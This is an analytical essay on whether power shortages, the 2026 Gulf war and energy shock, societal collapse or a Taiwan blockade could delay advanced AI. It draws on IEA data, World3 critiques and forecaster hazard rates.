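In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario would reach superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, in mid-2029. They expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly after 2025, so adding a delay for a power shortage would partly count the same slowdown twice.

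The next table applies the delay formula to these dates, counting from December 2026. It assumes that progress slows in proportion to compute, as in the Whitfill model, and that the shortage starts immediately.

| Forecast | Time left | Delay if power growth halves | Delay if power stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 | 1 year | 6 months | 2.3 years |
| OpenAI's supervised AI researcher in March 2028 | 1.3 years | 8 months | 2.9 years |
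| Superintelligence in mid-2029, at 65% of the *AI 2027* pace | 2.5 years | 1.3 years | 5.8 years |
| Month-long tasks in 2032, starting from Naam's twelve minutes | 5.4 years | 2.9 years | 13 years |
| Advanced AI in twenty years | 20 years | 11 years | 47 years |

The last column is extreme because data centres already under construction will add power for at least another year or two. It also becomes less meaningful over long periods because new power stations would have time to open.

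A one-year delay would move the AI Futures Project's date to 2028 and OpenAI's target to 2029. This would matter to companies and governments, but the AI Futures Project's own forecasts changed by at least that much during 2026. A three-year delay would move the two dates to 2030 and 2031, and a seven-year delay to 2034 and 2035. Even with a seven-year delay, both would come before 2040, the deadline in the proposed Metaculus question about energy decline. On Naam's figures, AI would also be able to do month-long tasks before 2040, but only just. A seven-year delay matters most to people who already expect advanced AI in the mid-2030s or later, because it gives slow threats such as oil depletion more time to take effect.

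If advanced AI is forecast for the end of 2027, delaying it by seven years would require progress to slow immediately to an eighth of its present pace. Even if no new power were added, progress would continue at about 30% of its present pace on these assumptions. Analysts expect much smaller shortages than that. If the largest developers had a sixth less compute than they planned, in line with Morgan Stanley's estimate of the power gap by 2028, they would be about two months behind schedule.

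## What did the war and energy shock of 2026 do to AI?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days, Iranian drones had damaged data centres in two neighbouring countries, and most seaborne oil and gas exports from the Persian Gulf had stopped. The war partly tests the claim that conflict or scarce energy will hold AI back.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

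On 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing to other companies. Debris from another strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* from RUSI, a London defence think tank. RUSI calls the attacks the first use of physical weapons against public cloud infrastructure. 404 Media reported that about 60 AWS services went down in the region. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and the water used to put out the fires did more damage.

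AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, separate data centres that back one another up, so customers can carry on if a fire destroys one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, so the usual backup plans failed. Customers were safe only if they also had copies somewhere more distant.

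Recovery has been slow. At the end of April, with a ceasefire in effect, 37 AWS services in the UAE were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs there to take several months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). By then, Bahrain had been hit again, and the whole AWS region there was offline. On 15 September, AWS gave up on recovering anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and plans its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

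These strikes caused a lasting loss of computing capacity, which no grid connection delay or water shortage has done. The loss was small, though. Most customers moved their work to other regions, and Fortune (2026) noted that the disruption stayed local, whereas earlier AWS software faults had caused outages around the world. RUSI's list of affected services includes banking, payments and consumer products but no AI training.

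Iran also threatened other companies. After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Google, Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. RUSI thinks that Iran probably didn't know whether the sites did any military work, and that it also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf. Attacking an AI campus worth tens of billions of dollars would serve that purpose even better.

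### Oil and gas

About a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade and almost a fifth of its liquefied natural gas (LNG) trade passed through the Strait of Hormuz in 2025. Oil flows through the strait fell from around 20 million barrels a day to an average of 2.7 million from March to May, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). An attack on 2 March also shut Ras Laffan in Qatar, the largest LNG plant in the world, which was still offline in late October. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Crisis Becomes the Biggest Threat to Energy Security, IEA Says* (2026) reports that the IEA considers the crisis bigger than the oil shocks of the 1970s.

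Other supplies made up part of the loss. The IEA's member countries agreed to release 400 million barrels from their emergency stocks, and Gulf producers sent some oil by pipeline to ports outside the strait. From March to September, world oil supply averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, a fall of 7–8%. Exporters elsewhere replaced about three-quarters of the missing LNG, according to the IEA's *The Middle East and Global Energy Markets*. Brent crude, the world benchmark, peaked in late April at more than 60% above its pre-war price. It fell during the ceasefire but rose again after the two sides resumed fighting in July.

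By October, the world was producing more oil than it used for the first time since the war began. Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026) cites an IEA figure of 105.4 million barrels a day for that month's output, still 2.9 million below a year earlier. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) describes some tankers getting through the strait with their tracking signals off. High prices had also made people use less. Brent still cost about $96 a barrel in mid-November, attacks on tankers continued, and nobody had negotiated an end to the war.

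*Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026), from the Russian state news outlet Sputnik, reports that the IEA put the total loss by then at 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas. That much oil would supply the world for about 27 days. Gas will take longer to recover because the damage in Qatar has closed old plants and delayed new ones. The IEA thinks the world could lose a total of 140 billion cubic metres of LNG between 2026 and 2030.

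### Fuel and power prices

Little of the world's electricity comes from oil, so the lost gas was the bigger threat to data centres. The IEA found that wholesale electricity in the European Union and Japan cost over 30% more in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Prices rose by less than 10% in India and barely changed in the United States, which produces its own gas. The US can export only as much gas as its LNG terminals can process, which limits how far a foreign shortage can raise domestic prices.

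A rise of that size adds only about 2% to the yearly cost of an AI data centre, which AI companies can easily afford. Poorer customers had to cut back. High fuel costs and shortages held down electricity use in Pakistan and Bangladesh, which depend on imported LNG and are sensitive to its price.

World electricity demand grew faster despite the war and energy shock. At mid-year, the IEA forecast that demand would grow 3.6% in 2026, up from 3% in 2025, and 3.8% in 2027. Several Asian and European countries burned more coal in place of gas, and solar output grew by about as much as in its record year of 2025.

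The largest disruption in the history of the oil market eased while electricity use grew faster than the year before. This is some evidence against the view that an oil shortage will end AI development. But people who hold that view are mostly worried about a decline lasting decades, with no emergency stocks left to release and every mine, ship and lorry competing for less fuel each year. A few months of shortage can't rule that out. Diesel is a better indicator of this danger than crude oil, because it runs construction machinery and data centres' backup generators, and its supply was still tight in November.

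### Helium and other supplies for chipmakers

Ras Laffan also produced helium, which companies separate from natural gas as they liquefy it. Before the war, Qatar supplied roughly 30% of the world's helium. Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and find leaks, and they have no good substitute for it in some steps. Liquid helium slowly boils away, so factories can't stockpile it for years as governments do with oil.

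A helium shortage is therefore one of the most plausible ways for a war in the Gulf to slow AI everywhere. The IEA's account of commodities affected by the closure covers aluminium, fertiliser and sulphur but not helium, so its figures can't show how severe the helium shortage became. Sulphur matters to chipmakers too, because refiners use sulphuric acid made from it to produce copper and nickel. About half of the seaborne sulphur trade passed through the strait.

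Sales of AI chips are indirect evidence of the shock's effect. According to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November, double that of a year earlier, and about 93% of it came from data centres. An advanced chip takes several months to make and package, so Nvidia's suppliers probably made most of those chips after Ras Laffan shut. Chipmakers can outbid most other users for helium, and the United States also produces large amounts of it.

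Nvidia could hardly have doubled its sales if the loss of Qatar's helium had seriously cut production of AI chips. The sales don't rule out a smaller cut, because higher prices can also raise revenue. The shortage of memory chips, which had other causes, also makes a small effect from helium hard to detect.

### Insurance and finance

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes war, so a company whose data centre is bombed may have to pay for the damage itself unless it has bought separate cover. It is unclear how much that cover now costs in the Gulf. Builders can reduce the risk by putting data centres underground. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes a seller of bunkers who says an underground site costs about twice as much to build and takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three years above ground. The extra construction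 cost is small next to the price of the chips, and an extra year of building would matter much more.

The war could also have cut off money for AI in other countries, because Gulf governments invest their oil and gas income in American technology companies. It did strain their budgets, but OpenAI still signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in the autumn, and funds from the region were reportedly discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*. These discussions suggest that the funds were still interested, though they may not lead to an investment.

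### The Gulf's own AI plans

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar together planned 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity before the war. The largest project is a five-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi, which includes Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI and its partners.

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argued in May that the plans would survive because governments are providing much of the money and can wait decades for a return, energy in the region is still cheap, and the Gulf is close to users in South Asia and East Africa. Soliman, a fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, relied partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who have an incentive to sound confident. He also reported that American technology companies were mostly keeping quiet about their plans, and that some were waiting to see how the war went. One large investor,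 Brookfield, had confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar would go ahead.

Soliman is less convincing on air defence, where he concludes that defending AI data centres is feasible. By 6 May, Iran had launched 5,208 drones, and 253 of them had hit something, so about 95% had failed to get through. But if each drone has a 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 at one campus has a 64% chance of at least one hit (1 − 0.95²⁰). One drone wouldn't destroy a gigawatt of computing, but it might destroy a substation that the whole campus depends on.

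The UAE seems to have reached a similar conclusion. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September, after Iran had named the Abu Dhabi project as a target, the country was replacing the single campus with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Splitting the campus need not slow training much, but it means building more power connections and defending more sites.

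The first part was still on schedule in late October, when EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that 200 megawatts should start operating in 2026. That is less than 1% of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025.

If the Gulf states had planned to build all 8 to 10 gigawatts by 2030, then abandoned them, and nobody had built a replacement, the world would have had 90 to 92 gigawatts of AI capacity that year instead of the 100 that Epoch AI projects. At the projected growth rate, capacity would reach 100 gigawatts four to five months late. The real delay would be shorter, because some of the Gulf capacity was planned for after 2030 and most of the chips would have gone to other countries.

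### What AI did in the same months

Amazon, whose data centres Iran bombed, committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company announced about $18 billion of data centres in Louisiana during the year. AWS earned $42.2 billion in the second quarter, while both of its damaged regions were disrupted.

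The IEA's November forecast of data centres' electricity use in 2030 was slightly higher than its April forecast. Smith and colleagues estimate 29% growth for American data centres in 2026, which is higher than their figure for 2025.

AI models also kept improving. Anthropic released stronger versions of Claude, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October. Developers trained some of these models on chips installed before the war, so a drop in chip deliveries in spring 2026 might not affect new models until 2027.

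These figures rule out a halt and make a large slowdown very unlikely, but they don't show how fast AI would have grown without the war. American data centres' electricity use rose by 29%, and nobody could tell from the totals if it would otherwise have risen by 32%. A delay of a few weeks could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Robust or lucky?

On one reading, 2026 showed that the AI industry is robust, because an energy shock that was enormous by the standards of the oil market did not stop it. The shock could have affected AI in at least five ways, but in each case companies found a substitute or paid more, or the damage stayed local.

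On the other reading, the industry was lucky that the shock hit where it did. Most AI computing is in the United States, out of range of Iranian drones and on a grid that runs largely on American gas. The same number of drones aimed at the largest AI campuses could have destroyed far more computing than Amazon lost in Bahrain. The war also never caused a gas shortage inside the United States, which would have forced utilities to choose between data centres and households.

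Luck played a part, but companies had also chosen to build where energy is plentiful and enemies are far away. Oil stocks helped too. The world drew them down by 410 million barrels between the end of February and the end of July, and the August issue of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) warned that these buffers were rapidly running out. Exports recovered before the stocks ran out, but another year with the strait almost closed would have been a much harder test.

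The robust reading is the better one for fuel and power prices, because AI companies' wealth would protect them in most crises. It should not be extended to physical destruction. More than six months after the strikes, one of the richest companies in the world had still not restored its Bahrain region, even though it could buy new chips from factories the war never touched, which it could not do in a war over Taiwan.

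The war in the Gulf provided little evidence about whether grid constraints could hold AI back, because a data centre in Virginia that was waiting for a transformer in February would have been waiting even without the war.

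## How likely is societal collapse before advanced AI arrives?

Societal collapse means a large and lasting loss of a society's population, production and institutions. Neither the war of 2026 nor COVID-19 came close to that. Industrial society has never collapsed worldwide, so nobody can work out the chance by counting past cases. People instead estimate it from computer models, theories about why earlier societies fell, or the judgments of forecasters with good track records.

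### How *The Limits to Growth* works

The best-known warning of collapse is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that built a computer model of the world called World3. The model is complex, but Meadows, Randers and Meadows, three of the book's authors, say its basic structure is easy to understand.

The World3 model has five parts: population, capital (such as factories), farming, non-renewable resources and pollution. Population and capital grow through feedback loops, because more people have more children, and more factories produce more goods, some of which go into building more factories. Other links between the parts slow this growth, but often after a long delay, so population and capital can grow past a sustainable level and then fall steeply.

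In the scenario called "business as usual", the fall happens in four steps:

1. As resources run down, extracting each further tonne takes more capital.
2. Investment goes into mines and wells instead of replacing worn-out factories.
3. Industrial output falls, which leaves less for farming and health care.
4. Death rates rise and the population shrinks.

In the 1972 version, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to Resilience, a website on energy and the environment. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), a Harvard master's thesis, puts the start of the collapse at about 2030. If those dates are right, collapse would come at about the same time as advanced AI in the earlier forecasts.

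The MIT team presented these runs as scenarios, not predictions. When they doubled the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. A scenario with very rapid technological progress had a milder decline. Human welfare stayed high only when people also chose smaller families and limited industrial output.

### Fitting scenarios to the past

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared four of the model's scenarios with real data on ten measures, including population, food, pollution and industrial output. The article grew out of Gaya Herrington's Harvard thesis, written under the name Branderhorst. The two closest fits were the scenario with doubled resources, which ends in a steep collapse, and the one with rapid technological progress, which doesn't.

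The data couldn't separate these two because they hardly differ before 2020, which is the main weakness of fitting scenarios to past trends. All four scenarios grow through the 20th century, as the real world did, so a good match with that growth is only weak evidence of whether a fall comes next. One reply to *What is the probability that future AI development will be seriously delayed* adds that the comparison gives every measure equal weight, so carbon dioxide counts no more than education spending.

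In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues went further and changed the model to fit data from the last 50 years. A program varied 35 of its parameters one at a time and kept the values that brought the model closer to the data. The average error was 18% lower than in the business-as-usual scenario. In the new version, resource depletion causes a collapse between 2024 and 2030.

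Several details make that date hard to trust. The error for resources, whose depletion causes the collapse, rose slightly, and the error for human welfare doubled. The program set the share of working-age people in the labour force at 1.02, although a share can't exceed 1. It also raised the time pollution takes to have an effect from 20 years to 116. When the program started from twice the original estimate of the world's resources, it arrived at a higher estimate and fitted the data slightly better, so the data don't show how much is left.

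Nebel and colleagues accept that nobody can rely on the timing of the peak, and that the World3 model is valid only while the world is growing, because people would reorganise their economies during a collapse. They see early signs of a turn in the Human Development Index, which fell from 2019, and in the death rate, which rose in 2020. But those were pandemic years, and Nebel and colleagues acknowledge that World3 can't reproduce short shocks.

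Almost three of the seven years from 2024 to 2030 have passed. World electricity demand grew faster in 2026 than in 2025, which would be strange if industry had begun to collapse. A collapse could still start by 2030, but it would have to be sudden.

### Prices and substitutes

Economists objected to the model from the start. William Nordhaus complained in 1973 that none of its relationships came from real data. Branderhorst replies that the MIT team did use historical data to set the model's numbers. Still, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) found that its assumptions about resources and pollution, the two triggers of collapse, are hard to check against available data.

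A better objection is that World3 leaves out much of what people do when prices change. If copper becomes scarce, its price rises, so mining companies look for more and manufacturers use less or switch to aluminium. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the ecologist Paul Ehrlich that a basket of five metals would not get more expensive over ten years, and Simon won. The bet is weak evidence, because Ehrlich would have won it in some other decades and World3 doesn't model single metals.

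Branderhorst points out that pollution still causes collapse in some of the model's scenarios that assume perfect substitutes or even endless resources. That defence is fair if the substitutes are as dirty as what they replace, but it is weaker for solar and wind power, which reduce both fuel use and the pollution from burning fuel. The LessWrong reply argues that leaving out this kind of substitution was reasonable in 1972 but isn't now.

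### Energy return and ore grades

Some people who expect collapse focus on energy return on investment, the energy a source delivers divided by the energy spent on getting it. The share left over for everything else is:

*net share = 1 − (1 ÷ energy return)*

An energy source that returns 20 units of energy for each unit spent producing it leaves 95% of its energy for society. At a return of 10 it leaves 90%, at 5 it leaves 80%, and at 2 only half. Society could therefore easily absorb a fall from 20 to 10, but a fall from 5 to 2 would be a disaster. People who disagree about this argument often disagree about how high the return is now.

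The return on oil has been falling. Production of conventional crude peaked between 2005 and 2008, and the growth since then has come from fracking, oil sands and deepwater wells, where oil costs more to extract. The LessWrong poster feared that living standards would fall to pre-industrial levels between about 2030 and 2050. But the whole AI boom came after the peak in conventional crude, which shows that the end of growth in the cheapest oil doesn't bring collapse quickly.

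Oil's energy return matters less if other sources take its place. According to the LessWrong reply, the world's solar resource is 170,000 terawatts, while people use less than 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds. People could collect only a tiny part of that sunlight, but that would be enough. Renewables made up 585 GW of the 632 GW of generating capacity that the world added in 2024. However, according to the same reply, running a grid entirely on renewables would still be unrealistically hard and expensive in places without plenty of hydropower or geothermal energy.

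Falling ore grades raise a similar worry. Miners take the richest rock first, so they later have to dig and crush more for each tonne of metal. In Chile's copper mines, the average grade fell by almost 29% in a decade. Energy use there rose 46% between 2003 and 2013 while copper output rose 30%, so each tonne took about 12% more energy. At that pace, the energy needed per tonne would double in about 60 years. This would make power lines and data centres more expensive, but the increase is far too slow to stop advanced AI if it would otherwise arrive in the next decade or two.

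### Complexity, ageing and trade

*The collapse of complex societies*, by Butterick, summarises a more general theory from a 1988 book by the anthropologist Joseph Tainter. According to Tainter, societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, laws, armies and specialists. Each addition takes resources to maintain and tends to help less than the last. Eventually a society uses so much of its resources to maintain itself that it has little left for emergencies, and it collapses after a war or drought that it would once have survived.

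Tainter gave no date for a collapse and found it hard to say whether industrial society had passed the point where returns on complexity start to decline. Without an agreed way to measure complexity or its benefits, we can't use his theory to estimate whether the danger is 10 or 200 years away. The theory does suggest that the risk rises over time, and that the next collapse will be global because modern societies depend on one another. Tainter thought an abundant new source of energy could postpone it.

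The argument that falling birth rates could cause a collapse has a clearer timetable. *Dueling Lines* takes it from Peter Zeihan, a writer on geopolitics, and suggests that a resulting breakup of world trade could push advanced AI beyond this century. But workforces shrink slowly and predictably, since nearly everyone who will be working in 2045 has already been born. It is also doubtful that ageing would end trade, because a country with too few workers has more reason to import goods. Ageing could make a collapse more likely in the 2040s or later, but it gives little reason to expect one by 2030.

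### Sudden catastrophes

Nuclear war could cause a collapse within days. In a survey described in Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), experts gave a median 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, gave 1%. But a war of that size between India and Pakistan might spare most of the world's data centres.

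Pandemics are more common but usually much less destructive. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, estimated a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill around a million people or more within ten years. COVID-19 killed far more than that, and AI kept advancing throughout. To cause a collapse, a disease would have to kill many more working-age people than COVID-19 did, or frighten enough workers away from power stations, ports and farms.

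A large solar storm would kill few people directly, but it can send damaging currents through long power lines. One in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours. A much bigger storm might destroy many large transformers at once, and replacing them would take years. Data centres with their own power plants could keep running, but the factories and ports that supply them might not.

### What forecasters expect

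The largest set of forecasts comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The superforecasters' median estimates were 0.85% by 2030, 3.85% by 2050 and 9.05% by 2100, according to a summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the experts' estimate as 20% by 2100.

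The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was higher. In October 2024, a page from its *Ragnarök Question Series* showed a 30% chance that the population would fall by at least 10% in some five-year period before 2100.

To compare these forecasts, we can turn each one into a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the rate is constant:

*yearly rate = −ln(1 − total chance) ÷ number of years*

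| Forecast | Total chance | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045, superforecasters | 1% | 0.05% |
| At least 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045, experts | 5% | 0.25% |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100, superforecasters | 9% | 0.12% |
| The same, experts | 20% | 0.3% |
| Population falls by at least 10% within five years, by 2100, Metaculus | 30% | 0.5% |

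The last three rows include catastrophes caused by AI. Most of those would come after advanced AI, so they shouldn't count toward the chance of collapse before it. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and excluding it lowers their total to about 7%. Metaculus forecasters gave a 37% chance that AI would be the cause if a global catastrophe happened. Removing that share lowers the Metaculus yearly rate from 0.5% to about 0.3%.

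These numbers are unreliable, partly because answers can depend on how the question is asked. When researchers asked members of the public for the odds of extinction ("one in so many") instead of a percentage, the answers were about a million times lower. The format probably affects superforecasters and experts less, but nobody has shown how much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that people who did well on short-term questions didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, so we can't use their records to decide whose estimate to trust.

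Forecasters have underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which both groups also underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. If forecasters still underestimate AI progress, advanced AI is more likely to arrive before a collapse than their forecasts imply.

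### A forecast that multiplied the risks

A much higher estimate of disruption comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten things that would all have to go right and estimated the chance of each, assuming that the ones before it had. Three of them concern disasters:

| Step | Chance of avoiding derailment by 2043 | How they reached it |
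|---|---|---|
| War | 70% | 40% chance of a severe war, and a 75% chance that it delays AI past the deadline |
| Pandemic | 90% | 5% risk from natural diseases and 5% from engineered ones |
| Depression | 95% | 10% chance of one, and a 50% chance that it delays AI past the deadline |

Multiplying these probabilities gives a 60% chance of avoiding all three, and so a 40% chance that at least one derails AI. That is about 2.6% a year, about 20 times the superforecasters' rate for catastrophe.

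The two rates differ so much because they measure different things. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would count a war in 2041 as a derailment if it delayed AI from 2042 to 2044. When they moved the deadline to 2100, the combined chance of derailment by these disasters fell from 40% to 16%, because there was time to recover. Most of the risk they describe is therefore a risk of delay.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance of what they called transformative AGI by 2043. Removing the three disasters from their calculation raises the estimate only to about 0.7%, because the technical steps alone make it very low. They noted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number, but argued that all ten steps were necessary.

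The deadline is still 17 years away, and their standard is higher than that for advanced AI, since it requires cheap robots and AI that does nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour. But parts of the forecast already look wrong. They thought it unlikely that early AI would greatly speed up AI research, whereas METR's evidence from Anthropic suggests that it has begun to. They also gave only a 16% chance that AI would become cheap enough, partly because they expected it to need roughly as much computing as a human brain, and their estimate for the brain was very high. AI agents now finish some research tasks that take people several hours, and companies can already afford to run hundreds of thousands of the chips these agents use.

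### The race as a sum

We can now combine the two dates. Suppose that collapse and advanced AI each have a constant hazard rate. In any short period before either has happened, their chances of happening next are in the same proportion, so:

*chance that collapse comes first = collapse rate ÷ (collapse rate + AI rate)*

If AI has a 50% chance of arriving within a given number of years (the median), its annual rate of arrival is 0.693 divided by that number. A median of five years gives 13.9% a year, and a median of 20 years gives 3.5%. With an annual collapse rate of 0.5% and a five-year median for AI, the chance that collapse comes first is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 13.9), or about 3%.

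| Yearly collapse risk | AI's median arrival in 5 years | AI's median arrival in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 13% |
| 2% | 13% | 37% |

These are illustrations, not forecasts. Collapse would be more likely than not to come first only if its yearly risk were higher than AI's yearly rate of arrival, which is almost 14% with the five-year median and 3.5% with the 20-year median. None of the catastrophe forecasts above is close to either figure.

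Collapse is more likely to come first if its risk rises over time, as Tainter's theory and the argument from ageing both imply, and the effect is larger the further away advanced AI is. If the risk starts at 0.5% a year and doubles every ten years, the chance that collapse comes first rises from 3% to about 6% with the five-year median, and from 13% to about 36% with the 20-year median.

Suppose the median estimate for advanced AI is five years away. If collapse were certain to come at the end of 2030, it would have a 57% chance of coming first, because AI would have only four years to arrive before it. If collapse were certain to come at the end of 2050, the chance would be under 4%. So it matters a lot that the evidence for World3's date of 2024–2030 is weak.

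The two risks can also affect each other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect progress in AI to make war more likely, because a country that is falling behind might attack before its rival gains a decisive advantage. The risk of collapse would then be highest just before advanced AI arrives. A single cause could also both raise the risk of collapse and delay AI. If a long depression raised the yearly collapse risk from 0.5% to 2% and pushed the median estimate for AI's arrival from five years away to ten, the chance that collapse comes first would rise from 3% to 22%. But AI that is not yet advanced might lower the risk of collapse by helping people design vaccines or run power grids.

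### How large a breakdown would stop AI?

Whether a catastrophe kills 10% of humanity is a poor measure of whether it would stop AI. If most of the deaths were in countries with few data centres and no chip factories, AI development might slow for a few years and then continue. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, yet governments paid for some of the first electronic computers during the war.

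AI could also stop after a disaster with far fewer deaths, if the disaster broke the supply of chips. For decline to end AI development, it would have to do at least one of these things for many years:

- keep power from nearly all large data centres
- stop the production of advanced chips everywhere
- leave no government or company able to pay for large training runs

Computing capacity would remain for some time after chip production stopped. Epoch AI estimates that capacity has been growing 2.6-fold a year, which would make most chips in use nearly new. If chips last five years and factories shipped nothing more, about 1% of capacity would reach the end of its life in the first year, about 14% within three years, and all of it within five. Owners would keep old chips longer in an emergency, but they would also run short of spare parts.

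After a breakdown in chipmaking, the number of working AI chips would therefore stop growing at first and fall only after several years. If advanced AI were two years away, developers might still reach it with the chips they had.

### Taiwan

Chipmaking is the part of the AI industry most at risk from a single event. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited figures showing that Taiwan had 92% of the world's most advanced chip manufacturing in 2019. They wrote in 2023 that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made all advanced AI chips. Those figures are old, and TSMC has been building factories in Arizona, but the industry still depends heavily on Taiwan.

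A war could stop Taiwan's chip production even if no bomb hit a factory. Taiwan's government or its allies might sabotage the plants to keep China from using them. Engineers might refuse to work. Suppliers abroad could withhold gases and spare parts, or disable the machines' software remotely. Even if China took the island peacefully and the factories kept running, China could send the chips to its own companies.

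Forecasters disagree about how likely China is to invade or blockade Taiwan. In October 2025, a Metaculus question by the user casens (2022) showed a 12% chance of an invasion before 2028. A related question, listed beside it in November 2025, gave a full-scale blockade a 40% chance before 2030 and 70% before 2035, or about 12% to 13% a year. If the median arrival time for advanced AI were five years, a blockade would have almost an even chance of coming first.

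I would not put much weight on so high a figure.

Only 90 people had answered the question, and they had no money at stake. In *Where There Is No Will*, Hõbepappel (2026) thinks an attack is unlikely for now. Dismissals have left China's top military body with just two men, both of whom have other demanding jobs, and the armed forces haven't adopted the joint training they would need for a blockade or invasion. Hõbepappel also considers the more worrying possibility that Xi Jinping removed his top general for thinking an early attack wasn't feasible.

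Even so, a blockade of Taiwan is far more likely than a global collapse, and it would do more damage to AI than any power shortage described so far. Moving chip production to other factories would take years, because they have little spare capacity and engineers must adapt each design to a new process. Chip prices would rise sharply as AI companies competed with phone makers for the remaining supply.

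Computing capacity could still grow during a blockade of Taiwan. If factories elsewhere supplied a quarter of the AI chips that the world would otherwise have received, total capacity would grow by about 40% in the first year instead of 160%. Software would also keep improving. A two-year blockade might then delay advanced AI by about two years, or longer if Taiwan's factories were destroyed. The conflict would end AI development altogether only if it grew into something much larger, such as a nuclear war between the United States and China.

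### Would governments protect AI or abandon it?

In a long crisis, governments would decide who gets the remaining power, chips and money. They could protect AI with a fairly small share of these if they wanted to. If the United States lost half of its 1,318 GW of generating capacity, 5 GW for the most important data centres would be less than 1% of what remained.

Military competition gives governments a reason to keep building AI during a crisis. Tainter argued that no country can choose to slow its own growth, because a rival would then dominate it, and the same logic applies to AI. During the Second World War, the United States spent heavily on the atomic bomb while it rationed petrol and sugar. The Gulf states also kept most of their AI plans in 2026 while Iran was attacking them.

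Economic hardship without a military threat has often slowed technological development. US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Great Depression and didn't return to their earlier peak until the 1960s, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. They also suggest that the mild recession of 1969 helped end plans for space travel beyond the Moon, because Congress cut the budget. Voters who already oppose data centres would probably object more if their own power were rationed.

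Governments would therefore be more likely to protect AI in a war than in a slow decline, and they would probably protect a few military or national projects rather than commercial services. That would be enough to keep research going for some years. But no government could protect the supply of new chips on its own, because the materials, machines and skills come from many countries. If world trade stayed broken for longer than the existing chips lasted, even a government determined to build advanced AI would have less computing power each year.
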